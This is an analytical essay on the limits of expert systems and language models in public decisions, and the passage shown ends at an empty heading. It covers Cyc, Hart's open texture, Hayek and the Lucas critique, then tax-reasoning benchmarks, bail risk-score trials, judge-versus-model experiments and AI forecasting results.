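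The upper estimate of the labour was therefore about right, while the number of rules was at least sixty times what Lenat had expected, though the two counts may not measure quite the same thing. The totals average about 15,000 rules per person per year, so typing speed can't have been the main obstacle. Cyc never reached the point where it could learn for itself. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for practical use. Liu finds no evidence that it ever had general intelligence. Wolfram's sympathetic *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) calls it a "magnificent experiment" but reports that Wolfram never managed to use it.

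Cyc is one project, and Liu describes its company as secretive, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the rules were wrong, incomplete or just hard to combine. Still, Cyc counts heavily against the idea that a large enough store of rules will start to grow by itself. It counts less against narrow systems, since a benefits office can do without many everyday facts. But even narrow systems need common sense sooner than one would expect. Bench-Capon asks whether a six-year-old could have posted a benefit claim, which is the kind of question Cyc was meant to answer.

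### Vehicles in the park

The argument from open texture would apply even if experts could state everything they know. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that every general term has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. In the penumbra the words alone don't determine the answer, so somebody has to decide what the rule should cover.

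Adding definitions replaces one problem with another. Suppose the council defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. The rule now bans an electric wheelchair and allows a horse and cart. If the council adds an exception for medical devices, someone has to decide whether an electric scooter is a medical device when its owner has a bad knee.

Some of the unclear wording in statutes is accidental, and translating it into logic can help to remove it. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) credits the American tax scholar Sarah Lawsky with the idea of formalising bills before they pass to prevent unintended ambiguity. A drafter who has to choose between "and" and "or" for the program will notice that the sentence could be read either way. Formalisation can't settle whether "vehicle" includes scooters if the drafter hasn't thought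 of them.

Defenders of rule programs usually reply that most cases are in the core and that the program can pass the rest to a person. This works only if the program can identify those other cases. Lon Fuller, Hart's American critic, asked about local patriots who want to put a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, so a rule program would forbid it without passing the case to a person, although the rule was presumably about noise and danger. In Ruth's housing case, the program marked "reasonable" as doubtful because somebody had foreseen that the word was vague, but nobody had marked "lives in", which would become doubtful if a tenant spent eight months in hospital.

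A deeper reply is that this argument isn't about expertise, because if the law really leaves a case open, a judge has no hidden knowledge of the answer either and has to choose. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, held instead that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which a judge finds by working out which principles best justify the law as a whole. A program that can't do this lacks expertise if Dworkin was right, but if Hart was right, it lacks the authority to choose, which better knowledge can't supply.

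### Knowledge that appears in trading

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could collect the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as the fact that a half-empty lorry is leaving for Leeds this afternoon. The people who know this can act on it at once, but the lorry will have left before a ministry can collect the information. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without needing to know why.

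Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who had argued with Hayek about planning since the 1930s, returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). A market, he wrote, is a device for solving a large set of equations by trial and error, and a computer could solve them in less than a second. For a single good the calculation looks like this:

```
tonnes that buyers want at price p       100 − 2p
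tonnes that sellers offer at price p      10 + p

100 − 2p = 10 + p      so p = 30, and 40 tonnes change hands
```

With thousands of goods, each equation contains many prices, but the principle is the same. Lange conceded that some economies might be too complex for any affordable computer, but this matters much less now than it did in 1967.

Hayek's point concerns the numbers in the equations. Suppose the planners think that buyers want 100 − *p* tonnes. Their computer will correctly calculate a price of 45, at which sellers offer 55 tonnes but buyers take only 10. In the 1930s, Lange had proposed an answer to this too, in which planners watch for unsold stock and lower the price until it disappears. This might work quite well for a standard good like tin, though more slowly than a market in which every seller can cut a price the same morning.

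Writing down knowledge works less well when nobody has it yet. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown. A manufacturer who has always used tin can't report what she would do at twice the price, because she has never had a reason to find out. When the price doubles, she experiments and may discover that aluminium is better. A government questionnaire would not have produced this information, and a faster computer would not have helped. Large companies do plan internally on a large scale, but they take many of their figures from the prices that others charge them.

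### When people react to the policy

*On the Limits of Economic Prediction* describes prediction as central to much of economics, especially in advising on policy. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas showed why prediction is especially difficult in that role. Forecasters use past data to estimate how people behave, but people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. If the government adopts a new policy and people notice, they revise their expectations, and those estimates no longer hold. Dubarle had made a similar complaint about the game of government, and Lucas applied it to the statistical models that governments were actually using.

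Suppose unemployment in a country follows this rule:

```
unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)
```

For years people have expected inflation of 2 percent, and it has varied a little around that figure. An expert system that learns from accurate data for these years, and makes no arithmetic errors, will conclude that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. It advises the government to raise inflation to 6 percent, which should reduce unemployment from 5 percent to 3. At first this works, because employers mistake higher prices for higher demand and hire more people. Then everybody comes to expect 6 percent inflation, and unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation stays at 6.

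Economists responded by modelling the aims of households and firms, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed, and deriving their reactions to policy from those aims. This partly answers the critique, but the modeller still has to know how people form their expectations, and economists disagree about that. The critique also has less force for small policy changes. Landlords may not notice if a housing ministry raises an income ceiling from 2,000 euros to 2,050.

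Errors accumulate when a program feeds each short-term forecast into the next, which weakens a 1980s argument for leaving long-term forecasts to expert systems. The argument was that human experts can predict the short-term effects of a small change, so a program that could do the same in many different situations could chain its forecasts to look decades ahead. But if each step is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of twenty steps is right only about 36 percent of the time. Lucas adds a reason to expect worse, since people have more time to adapt over decades than over months.

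*Limits of ‘expert systems’ for political-economic forecasting* (1989) attributes optimism about such systems partly to their success in fields such as medical diagnosis and mineral exploration. After comparing how human experts apply judgement with how the systems represent knowledge, it gives a "resounding endorsement" to continuing to employ the human experts. It also suggests that the comparison could help organisations manage them better. The paper bases its conclusion on reasoning about the two methods, not on a test of their performance. Still, the analogy it questions is certainly weak, because people can change their behaviour in response to a published forecast, while an ore deposit stays where it is.

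### Learning from text instead of interviews

Language models have weakened the argument from tacit knowledge the most. Hila blames the narrowness of expert systems on their dependence on designers for both data and rules. A language model doesn't need interviews with experts because it learns regularities from billions of examples, including many regularities that no author ever stated as a rule. Current models easily handle the examples of sleep, peanut butter and half a table. They do what Lenat wanted Cyc to do after its first few years, without first being given the rules that Cyc was supposed to need.

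Models still learn mainly from what people have recorded, and much of the knowledge people use at work isn't recorded anywhere. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on 459 questions about SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. The best model scored 77 percent in October 2026. All the models did badly where the answer depended on what a particular local office does, for example when someone misses an interview. The offices don't publish this, so models can't learn it by reading.

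A caseworker would solve part of the problem by asking questions, and a model can do the same. In the June version of the study, models averaged 28 percent when they had to answer at once and 53 percent when they could ask the claimant follow-up questions. Web search alone raised the average only to 33 percent. The models therefore often lacked a fact that the claimant could have told them. Dreyfus's argument still holds in a narrower form. Experts no longer have to explain their skill, but someone has to record evidence of it that a machine can learn from.

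### Turning a statute into a program

A language model can also write rules for an inference engine, which keeps the printout that made Ruth's case easy to check. The model reads the housing law and writes something like the three rules, then reads Ruth's file and writes down the facts. The inference engine, also called a solver, calculates the answer. The model can misread the law or the file, but it can't make a mistake in the arithmetic, because the solver does it.

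*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tried this on 100 invented tax cases under nine sections of the American tax code. In one version, the model wrote new rules and facts for each case. In another, people had already translated the statute, and the model only had to write down the facts after seeing five similar cases. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) also used rules translated by people, but changed the figures in the law and in the cases so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) had models turn whole American tax forms into a program once, then used that program for every taxpayer.

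| Test | Model | Correct when answering directly | Correct with a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tax cases, new rules written for each (Jurayj and colleagues) | o3 | 56% | 75% |
| The same cases (Jurayj and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 76% | 53% |
| The same cases, statute translated by people (Jurayj and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 76% | 86% |
| Yes-or-no tax questions with changed law and figures (Kordjamshidi and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 73% | 95% |
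| Full tax returns for 2025 (Han and colleagues) | GPT-6 | 66% | 100% |

GPT-5 dropped from 76 to 53 percent largely because programs failed to run or took too long, which left 34 cases without an answer. A missing answer is less harmful than a wrong one, because the taxpayer knows she needs help. Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only when two separate attempts agreed. One such combination, using the older model GPT-4.1 and a statute translated by people, gave 47 right answers, no wrong ones and 53 refusals.

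To compare these results, they estimated what each system would cost per taxpayer. A refusal costs 270 dollars, the average American's expense for filing a return. Overpaid tax counts in full, and a large underpayment brings a 20 percent penalty. The best system would cost an estimated 15.78 dollars per taxpayer. Because smaller underpayments add nothing to the total, the calculation reflects the taxpayer's interest, and a finance ministry would want a different one.

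The test with changed law is the most relevant to Bibel's hope for a system that can keep up with amendments. Without a program, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98 percent on the original questions to 73 percent when the figures changed, while the version with a program stayed at 95 percent. Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memorised test questions. Some of it may be because many of the new false statements were within 5 percent of the correct tax and therefore harder to spot. On questions that required no arithmetic, such as whether someone is a dependant, GPT-5 did better without the program, scoring 90 percent compared with 81 percent with it.

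Progress on full returns has been fast. In July 2025 the best model in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) calculated fewer than a third of them correctly. Fifteen months later, GPT-6 got them all right by the following method:

1. The model writes one small function for each line of each form, based on the official instructions.
2. The program runs on practice returns for which the correct value of every line is known.
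3. Where a line is wrong, the model rewrites that function, and the program runs again.
4. When every practice return comes out right, the researchers freeze the program and test it on returns that accountants wrote separately.

The result was more than 10,000 lines of code. Han and colleagues contrast this kind of automation with Direct File, the US tax agency's filing service, which took over two years and at least $16 million to build, though such a service needs much more than rules.

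The comparison between 66 and 100 percent isn't quite exact, because the two sets of returns may have differed. The percentages fit 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the program. On the previous year's forms, however, GPT-6's program got all 51 returns right. A larger worry is that the test returns exercised only about 73 percent of the branches in the rules (the paths that an "if" can lead to). Mistakes in the rest would not show up until a taxpayer with unusual circumstances used the program. When the researchers compared 50 lines written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program, they found six errors by the model and one in the reference program, which doubled a $200,000 amount for certain widowed taxpayers.

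Exceptions to exceptions have also caused trouble. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7 of 68 such cases about an invented law on spacecraft. They reran each of the seven ten times, and the model failed all 70 attempts. By April, Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of them, although no change had been announced. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine, and their engine's perfect score on these cases shows mainly that it follows the rules they gave it. But the unannounced change is a problem regardless of who reports it. If a housing office had tested the model in March, it would have been using a different one in April, and two tenants with the same facts could have received different answers.

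Some tests remained hard well into 2026. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), the best model solved only 44 percent of 35 tax cases chosen for their difficulty. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models search the statute as a file instead of reading it all at once. GPT-5.2 improved from 30 to 60 percent, while a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34 to 11. None of these models is the latest of its kind, and the success on full returns suggests that newer ones would do better.

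### Wrong answers in place of none

When a rule program has no rule for a case, it stops or prompts the user with a question, which an office can handle. A language model with no answer often produces something anyway. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that AI research tools from two leading legal publishers gave false information on 17 to 33 percent of test questions. Those tools had access to real legal databases, and their sellers had advertised them as largely free of the problem.

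Later models showed the same pattern in the tax tests. Without writing a program, GPT-5 answered all 100 invented cases, so all 24 of its failures were wrong answers. When it wrote a program for each case, it failed 47 times, but only 13 of those failures were wrong answers. In *DeonticBench*, Dou and colleagues found a similar trade-off with other models, which left more cases unanswered but gave fewer wrong answers when they wrote programs.

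Which method an office should prefer depends on whether the person using the answers can check them. A lawyer who checks every citation may accept some guesses in return for more answers, but a claimant at home has no practical way to check.

### Doubtful words, prices and reactions

The successes with tax provide little evidence about open texture. Jurayj and colleagues used a version of the statute that earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity, and Han and colleagues chose tax forms partly because they need little interpretation. Test returns also have a correct answer, which a program can use to check and repair itself, but there is no such answer for the army truck. In Ruth's case, testers could check the calculation of her income in the same way, but not the judgement that her rent is reasonable.

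Language models have nevertheless weakened the argument. A rule program could only check the truck against its definition of a vehicle. A current model will identify the memorial as an unusual case, explain what the rule was probably for, and set out the arguments on both sides. This makes it much easier to tell which cases to pass to a person, though a model can still miss one. Hart's point that somebody has to choose still stands. A well-argued opinion is useful to the person who chooses, but it doesn't show that the law required that choice.

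Hayek's argument now divides more clearly into two parts, one about collecting dispersed knowledge and the other about knowledge that people gain only by acting. Machines can collect far more dispersed knowledge than they could in Lange's day. A ministry that had only a few ratios from each factory in 1972 could now have a language model read every shift report, including the foreman's remark that the new bearings wear out too quickly. But no report would show what the manufacturer would do without tin, because she hasn't tried. Software agents could discover some of this by bidding for materials on her behalf, but they would be trading, so the planners would still be relying on a market.

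The Lucas critique still applies almost in full. A language model learns from the past, as the statistical models of the 1970s did, and a new policy may change the behaviour that its training data describe. Researchers can simulate people's reactions to a policy, but the simulated citizens tested so far have predicted individuals' answers to new questions poorly. Wide use of language models could make forecasting even harder. If landlords and the housing ministry ask the same model how rents will respond to a higher benefit, the landlords will take its forecast into account when they set the rent.

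## Whether outcomes improve

A system that lacks some of an expert's knowledge could still improve public decisions, because the people who make them now also make mistakes. Checking the answer is enough for a tax return, but a court that sets bail or a ministry that plans a reform also needs to know what happens afterwards to the people affected.

### What counts as a better outcome

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or has to deposit money first, which is called cash bail. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail. Suppose two courts each handle 100 similar defendants and make these mistakes:

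| | Released and arrested again | Given bail, but would have stayed out of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Court A | 10 | 20 |
| Court B | 16 | 10 |

Someone who thinks both mistakes are equally bad will prefer court B, which makes 26 mistakes to court A's 30. Someone who thinks an unnecessary bail is half as bad as a new arrest will count 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 for court A and 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 21 for court B, and prefer court A. More data about the courts won't settle which weighting is right. Anyone who claims that a system improves outcomes therefore has to say how much weight they give each kind of mistake.

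The results can also depend on what researchers compare. They can compare a system with a person, people who get the system's advice with people who don't, or an institution before and after a reform. A program may predict better than judges do, while judges who see its predictions decide no better than before. A court may also improve in the year it buys a program because it hired more staff that year. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, draws a similar distinction in a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, and finds that such aids have had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentences.

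### Formulas against experts

The oldest of these comparisons comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota published a short book on whether clinicians or simple formulas make better predictions. He had found about twenty studies in which both had predicted the same thing, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how a student would do at college. The formula did at least as well in all but one. In a study of college grades, counsellors who had interviewed the students predicted no better than a formula that used only a test score and the student's rank at school.

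Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, compared formulas with experts across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on how one counts, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 percent, with little difference in the rest. The usual summary, that formulas beat experts, is therefore a bit too strong. But a formula that only matches an expert is still much cheaper, and it always gives the same answer for the same information.

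Some clinicians objected that averages are irrelevant to an individual patient. Grove and Meehl answered in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* with the example of a forced game of Russian roulette. Anyone made to play once would choose a revolver with one bullet over a revolver with five, so probabilities matter even in a single case.

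Meehl thought it was sometimes right to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and you know that he broke his leg this morning. You would be right to ignore the formula, because it doesn't take broken legs into account. But people tend to make exceptions too readily, and most of their exceptions turn out to be wrong.

These studies tested predictions about individuals, mostly by psychologists and doctors. They didn't test whether patients or prisoners were better off when somebody acted on the formula.

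### Defendants who leave no outcome to check

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on several years of New York City arrests to predict which defendants would miss their court dates, the only risk that judges there were supposed to consider when deciding whom to release. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the program ranked as the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed a court date.

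Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so nobody can tell whether the program would have chosen better overall. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss court. The program would have jailed 10 of those 70 and released 10 of the 30 the judge jailed. If 7 of the 10 it would have jailed missed court, jailing them would have prevented those 7 failures. But any number of the 10 it would have released might have missed court, so the total under the program could have been anywhere from 7 to 17, compared with the judge's 14.

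This is called the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is common well beyond criminal justice. A bank, for instance, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

One solution is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same records. But the judge may have jailed a man because he threatened a witness in the corridor, which isn't in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also used the differences between judges. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, so a strict judge and a lenient one see similar people. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

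1. The lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court.
2. The strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 15 of the 80 miss court.
3. The program starts from the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 it considers most likely to miss court. Since all 90 went home, we know what each of them did. If 6 of the 10 missed court, 12 failures remain among the other 80.
4. The program and the strict judge have now each released 80 people, with 12 failures for the program and 15 for the judge.

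This comparison doesn't require guessing how anyone would behave, but it only tests the program's choice of additional people to jail, so it can't show whether the program would be right to release someone whom even the lenient judge jailed.

The study's best-known figures depend on a guess about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In a simulation where the program ranked every defendant, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population fell by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. "Crime" here chiefly means missed court dates. Some gain remained when the researchers assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggest. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) is more critical of such simulations, because every method of filling in the missing outcomes rests on assumptions that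 nobody can verify.

To find out why the judges did worse, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions. They concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal. A defendant's manner in the courtroom might be such noise, which would fit Meehl's explanation. But the study shows only what might have happened if the program had decided instead of the judges, and in practice courts have given judges the scores as advice.

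### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score used in dozens of American jurisdictions, in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses the defendant's age and eight factors from the criminal record to rate the risk that the person will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime. Another formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the score only in randomly selected cases.

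*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. The score could be calculated for every defendant, so the judge's rate of agreement with it can be measured even for cases where the judge hadn't seen it.

| | Cases without the score | Cases with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases, score recommends release | 510 | 543 |
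| Judge releases, score recommends bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge sets bail, score recommends release | 89 | 70 |
| Judge sets bail, score recommends bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge's disagreement with the score fell from 30 percent of cases to 24 percent, so the judge did pay some attention to it. The share of defendants who had to post bail stayed at about a quarter, but the score changed which ones did.

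Because the trial assigned defendants to the two groups at random, the researchers can measure the change in unnecessary bail despite the missing outcomes. If each group has 100 defendants, about the same number in each would stay out of trouble if released, say 70, though in reality nobody knows the figure. If the judge releases 60 of those 70 without the score and 63 with it, unnecessary bail falls by three, from 10 to 7. If the unknown number were 80 instead, it would fall from 20 to 17, which is also three.

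The judge made about as many mistakes with the score as without it, with no significant difference, and was not reliably right when overruling it. The estimates were fairly precise, but they come from interim data covering about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

The score alone would have been harsher than the judge and imposed bail unnecessarily on more people. The data favour the judge over the score if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that, they don't clearly favour either. For new violent crimes the threshold was only 0.35, according to the 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The team also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it was harsher than the judge too. That is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. But a better model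 would still have had only a dozen facts about each defendant, whereas the judge held a hearing.

The team looked for the cases in which showing the score would help most. They found a small group with high ratings on everything. Showing the score only in those cases would have cut the judge's error rate by about one percentage point.

### Why a good prediction can leave decisions no better

The score predicts what a defendant will do if released. A judge also needs to know whether bail would change it. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent chance of a new arrest if released. Bail would cut the first one's chance to 10 percent and leave the second one's where it is. Count a new arrest as 1 and the burden of bail as 0.2:

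```
                     release      bail
first defendant        0.4        0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3     bail is better
second defendant       0.4        0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6     release is better
```

Two defendants can have the same risk score but respond differently to bail, so a judge can't tell them apart even with a perfect score. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose scores that account for what would happen under each decision. They distinguish four groups: people who wouldn't reoffend under either decision, people who would reoffend under both, people who would reoffend only if the judge didn't require bail, and people who would reoffend only if the judge did, perhaps because they lose their job while in jail.

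A second trial of the Public Safety Assessment covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah judges decide from the file, without a hearing, and they were much harsher than the score recommended. They released 18 percent of defendants without bail when they didn't see the score and 24 percent when they did, so the advice visibly affected decisions in this trial. Whether it improved them again depends on how one weighs the burden of bail against other outcomes. The more weight that burden gets, the better the decisions made with the score look, but for some combinations of weights the data don't show which decisions were better.

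Judges may also have aims that the score leaves out. Virginia has given its judges risk scores for sentencing since the early 2000s. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores affected sentences, but they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations. The 2019 version of the paper explains that young offenders get high scores because they reoffend more often, and that judges were more lenient with them anyway. Many people think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old who did the same thing. A judge who is lenient for that reason hasn't mispredicted the risk, even though the sentence does less to prevent crime.

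In hiring, the employer's aim is simpler. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that began to use a job test for low-skilled service work. Staff hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers who often went against its recommendations hired people who left sooner. If these managers thought they knew something important that the test had missed, they were mostly mistaken.

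Some judges are better than others at overruling an algorithm. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who overruled a bail algorithm. About 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overruled it, and the other 10 percent did better. An average over all judges would hide this second group, and a court that forbade judges to overrule the algorithm would lose the group's better decisions.

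Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on people working with AI. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI was better than the person, people made the results worse by overruling it when it was right. The problem doesn't depend on the quality of the systems tested, which are now old. As AI improves, a larger share of those decisions to overrule it will be wrong, unless people also get better at judging when to overrule it.

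### Advice from language models in offices

Language models can argue for a recommendation as well as make one. In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested how such advice affected 3,793 British and American adults. *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) reports that a model's advice reduced the sunk cost bias, the habit of sticking with something because one has already paid for it, in a scenario about choosing a meeting room. The effect varied with the bias and the design of the advice, and a model could also supply a plausible reason for a bad choice. The results come from an online survey and may not carry over to real administrative decisions, such as those made in a benefits office with a backlog.

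Governments have run larger trials with their own staff, but these mostly measured time. The British government reported in June 2025 that 20,000 civil servants who used Microsoft's Copilot saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimate. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade also found that some tasks went faster, but it found no robust evidence that productivity had risen. Neither trial was designed to test whether citizens got better decisions. An office like Ruth's could test this by giving its housing officers the model's advice on a random half of the claims and having experienced lawyers review all the decisions without knowing which were made with the advice.

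### Whole courts before and after

A trial that randomises individual cases misses effects on the institution as a whole. A judge who has seen the score for half the defendants may think differently about the other half, and a court that trusts its scores may close part of its jail. Researchers look for these effects by comparing the whole institution before and after it adopts the tool.

MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after its reforms, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county adopted other policies at the same time. It had also used a different risk score before 2014, so the evaluation can't show the effect of introducing a score where there was none. New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, also reduced their use of jail as part of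 reforms that included a risk score. According to Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026), those reforms were far-ranging and included programmes that send people to treatment instead of jail. A risk score may have helped in all three places, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much.

The effect of a tool can also fade, as it did in Kentucky. In 2011 the state required its judges to consider a risk score before deciding on bail. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. Kentucky's judges released somewhat more defendants at first but gradually returned to their old habits, while missed court dates rose slightly. An evaluation of only the first six months would have reported that the tool succeeded in raising release rates.

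### The same appeal for judges and a language model

Bail decisions have an observable outcome, since a defendant either appears in court or doesn't. After most legal decisions, nothing happens that would show whether the judge was right, so researchers have given judges and language models the same invented case and looked at what influences their decisions.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) reused an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an appeal in an international war crimes case. The case file had four versions, each pairing a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that either agreed with precedent or didn't. The legal question and the facts relevant to the defendant's guilt were the same whether he was sympathetic or not.

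| | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | little or none | strong |
| Law students | strong | little or none |
| GPT-4o | strong | little or none |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in 2024, decided as the students did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

The comparison is less even than it looks in the table. The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, so only about eight read each version, and a moderate effect of precedent could easily have gone unnoticed. The judges also worked under time pressure, in a field of law that most of them never deal with. A hundred answers from GPT-4o are more like one judge deciding the case a hundred times than like a hundred judges.

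In a second experiment, published in 2026, the same pair asked GPT-5 which state's law applied in a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided earlier. GPT-5 always gave the answer that the researchers considered legally correct, while the judges gave it 52 percent of the time. Some of the judges who answered differently probably got the law wrong. Others had a version of the file in which the law was a flexible standard, and may have used the discretion it gave them.

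The models are certainly more consistent than human judges, and it is good that a defendant's charm doesn't sway them, but this doesn't show that they make better decisions. Agreement with precedent is a good measure of a decision only if the precedent is good and really covers the case. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v Ferguson*, and in 1954 it ruled against segregation in public schools in *Brown v Board of Education*. A scoring system based on precedent would have marked the second decision as an error. Most judges never hear a case like that, and lower courts are right to follow precedent they dislike. Still, somebody has to notice when a precedent has become indefensible, and people often begin to notice because they sympathize with those it harms.

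Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judgement in the legal system and not try to replicate it in full. Their experiment showed that judges depart from precedent when they like the defendant, which gives defendants whom nobody likes a reason to prefer GPT-4o. The conclusion may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because it couldn't show that these departures make the law better.

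### Forecasts of political and economic events

Political and economic forecasts are easier to score, because the election eventually takes place or the inflation figure comes out. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring forecasts in the 1980s, after noticing that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going. Over about twenty years he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts, and in 2005 he reported that they had done little better than simple rules such as "things will carry on as before". He later found that some amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, do much better year after year, and they are now the standard for AI to match.

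Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly has teams of AI programs compete with a team of its professional forecasters. Each side's score depends on the probability it gave to what actually happened. On the usual formula, the programs' score for a question is

```
100 × ln (programs' probability / professionals' probability)
```

where ln is the natural logarithm. The score is zero if both gave the same probability, and negative if the professionals gave the higher one. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for the AI team:

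| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave a 70 percent chance to something that then happened, a score of −20 means that the programs gave it about 57 percent, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 69.8 percent. The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. The choice of programs also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.

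Other contests had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. On 20 August a program led the summer Metaculus Cup, and programs held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports both results. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

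AI advice also seems to help people forecast. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 991 people, some of whom could consult an assistant based on a leading language model of the time. The forecasts of people with this assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than those of a control group, who used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. It's less clear what most people would add to the forecasts of today's programs.

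For Bibel's purposes this is the most impressive result so far. A ministry can now get a forecast as good as a superforecaster's on almost any question within minutes. But it most needs forecasts of what will happen if it adopts a policy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as the best people on ordinary questions, but lists these conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

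Forecasts of a policy's effects are hard to score for the same reason that bail decisions are. Suppose a program predicts that rents will rise by 5 percent if the ministry raises the income ceiling for housing benefit and by 2 percent if it doesn't. If the ministry raises the ceiling and rents go up by 5 percent, the first forecast was right, but nobody can check the second, and the effect of the policy is the difference between the two. Even two good forecasts can mislead. If ministries tend to raise the ceiling when rents are already climbing, rents will rise faster after an increase whether or not the increase causes it. Randomised trials solve this problem for defendants and could solve it for some policies if a country tried them in a random selection of districts first, but few finance ministers can test a budget this way.

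### Results by field

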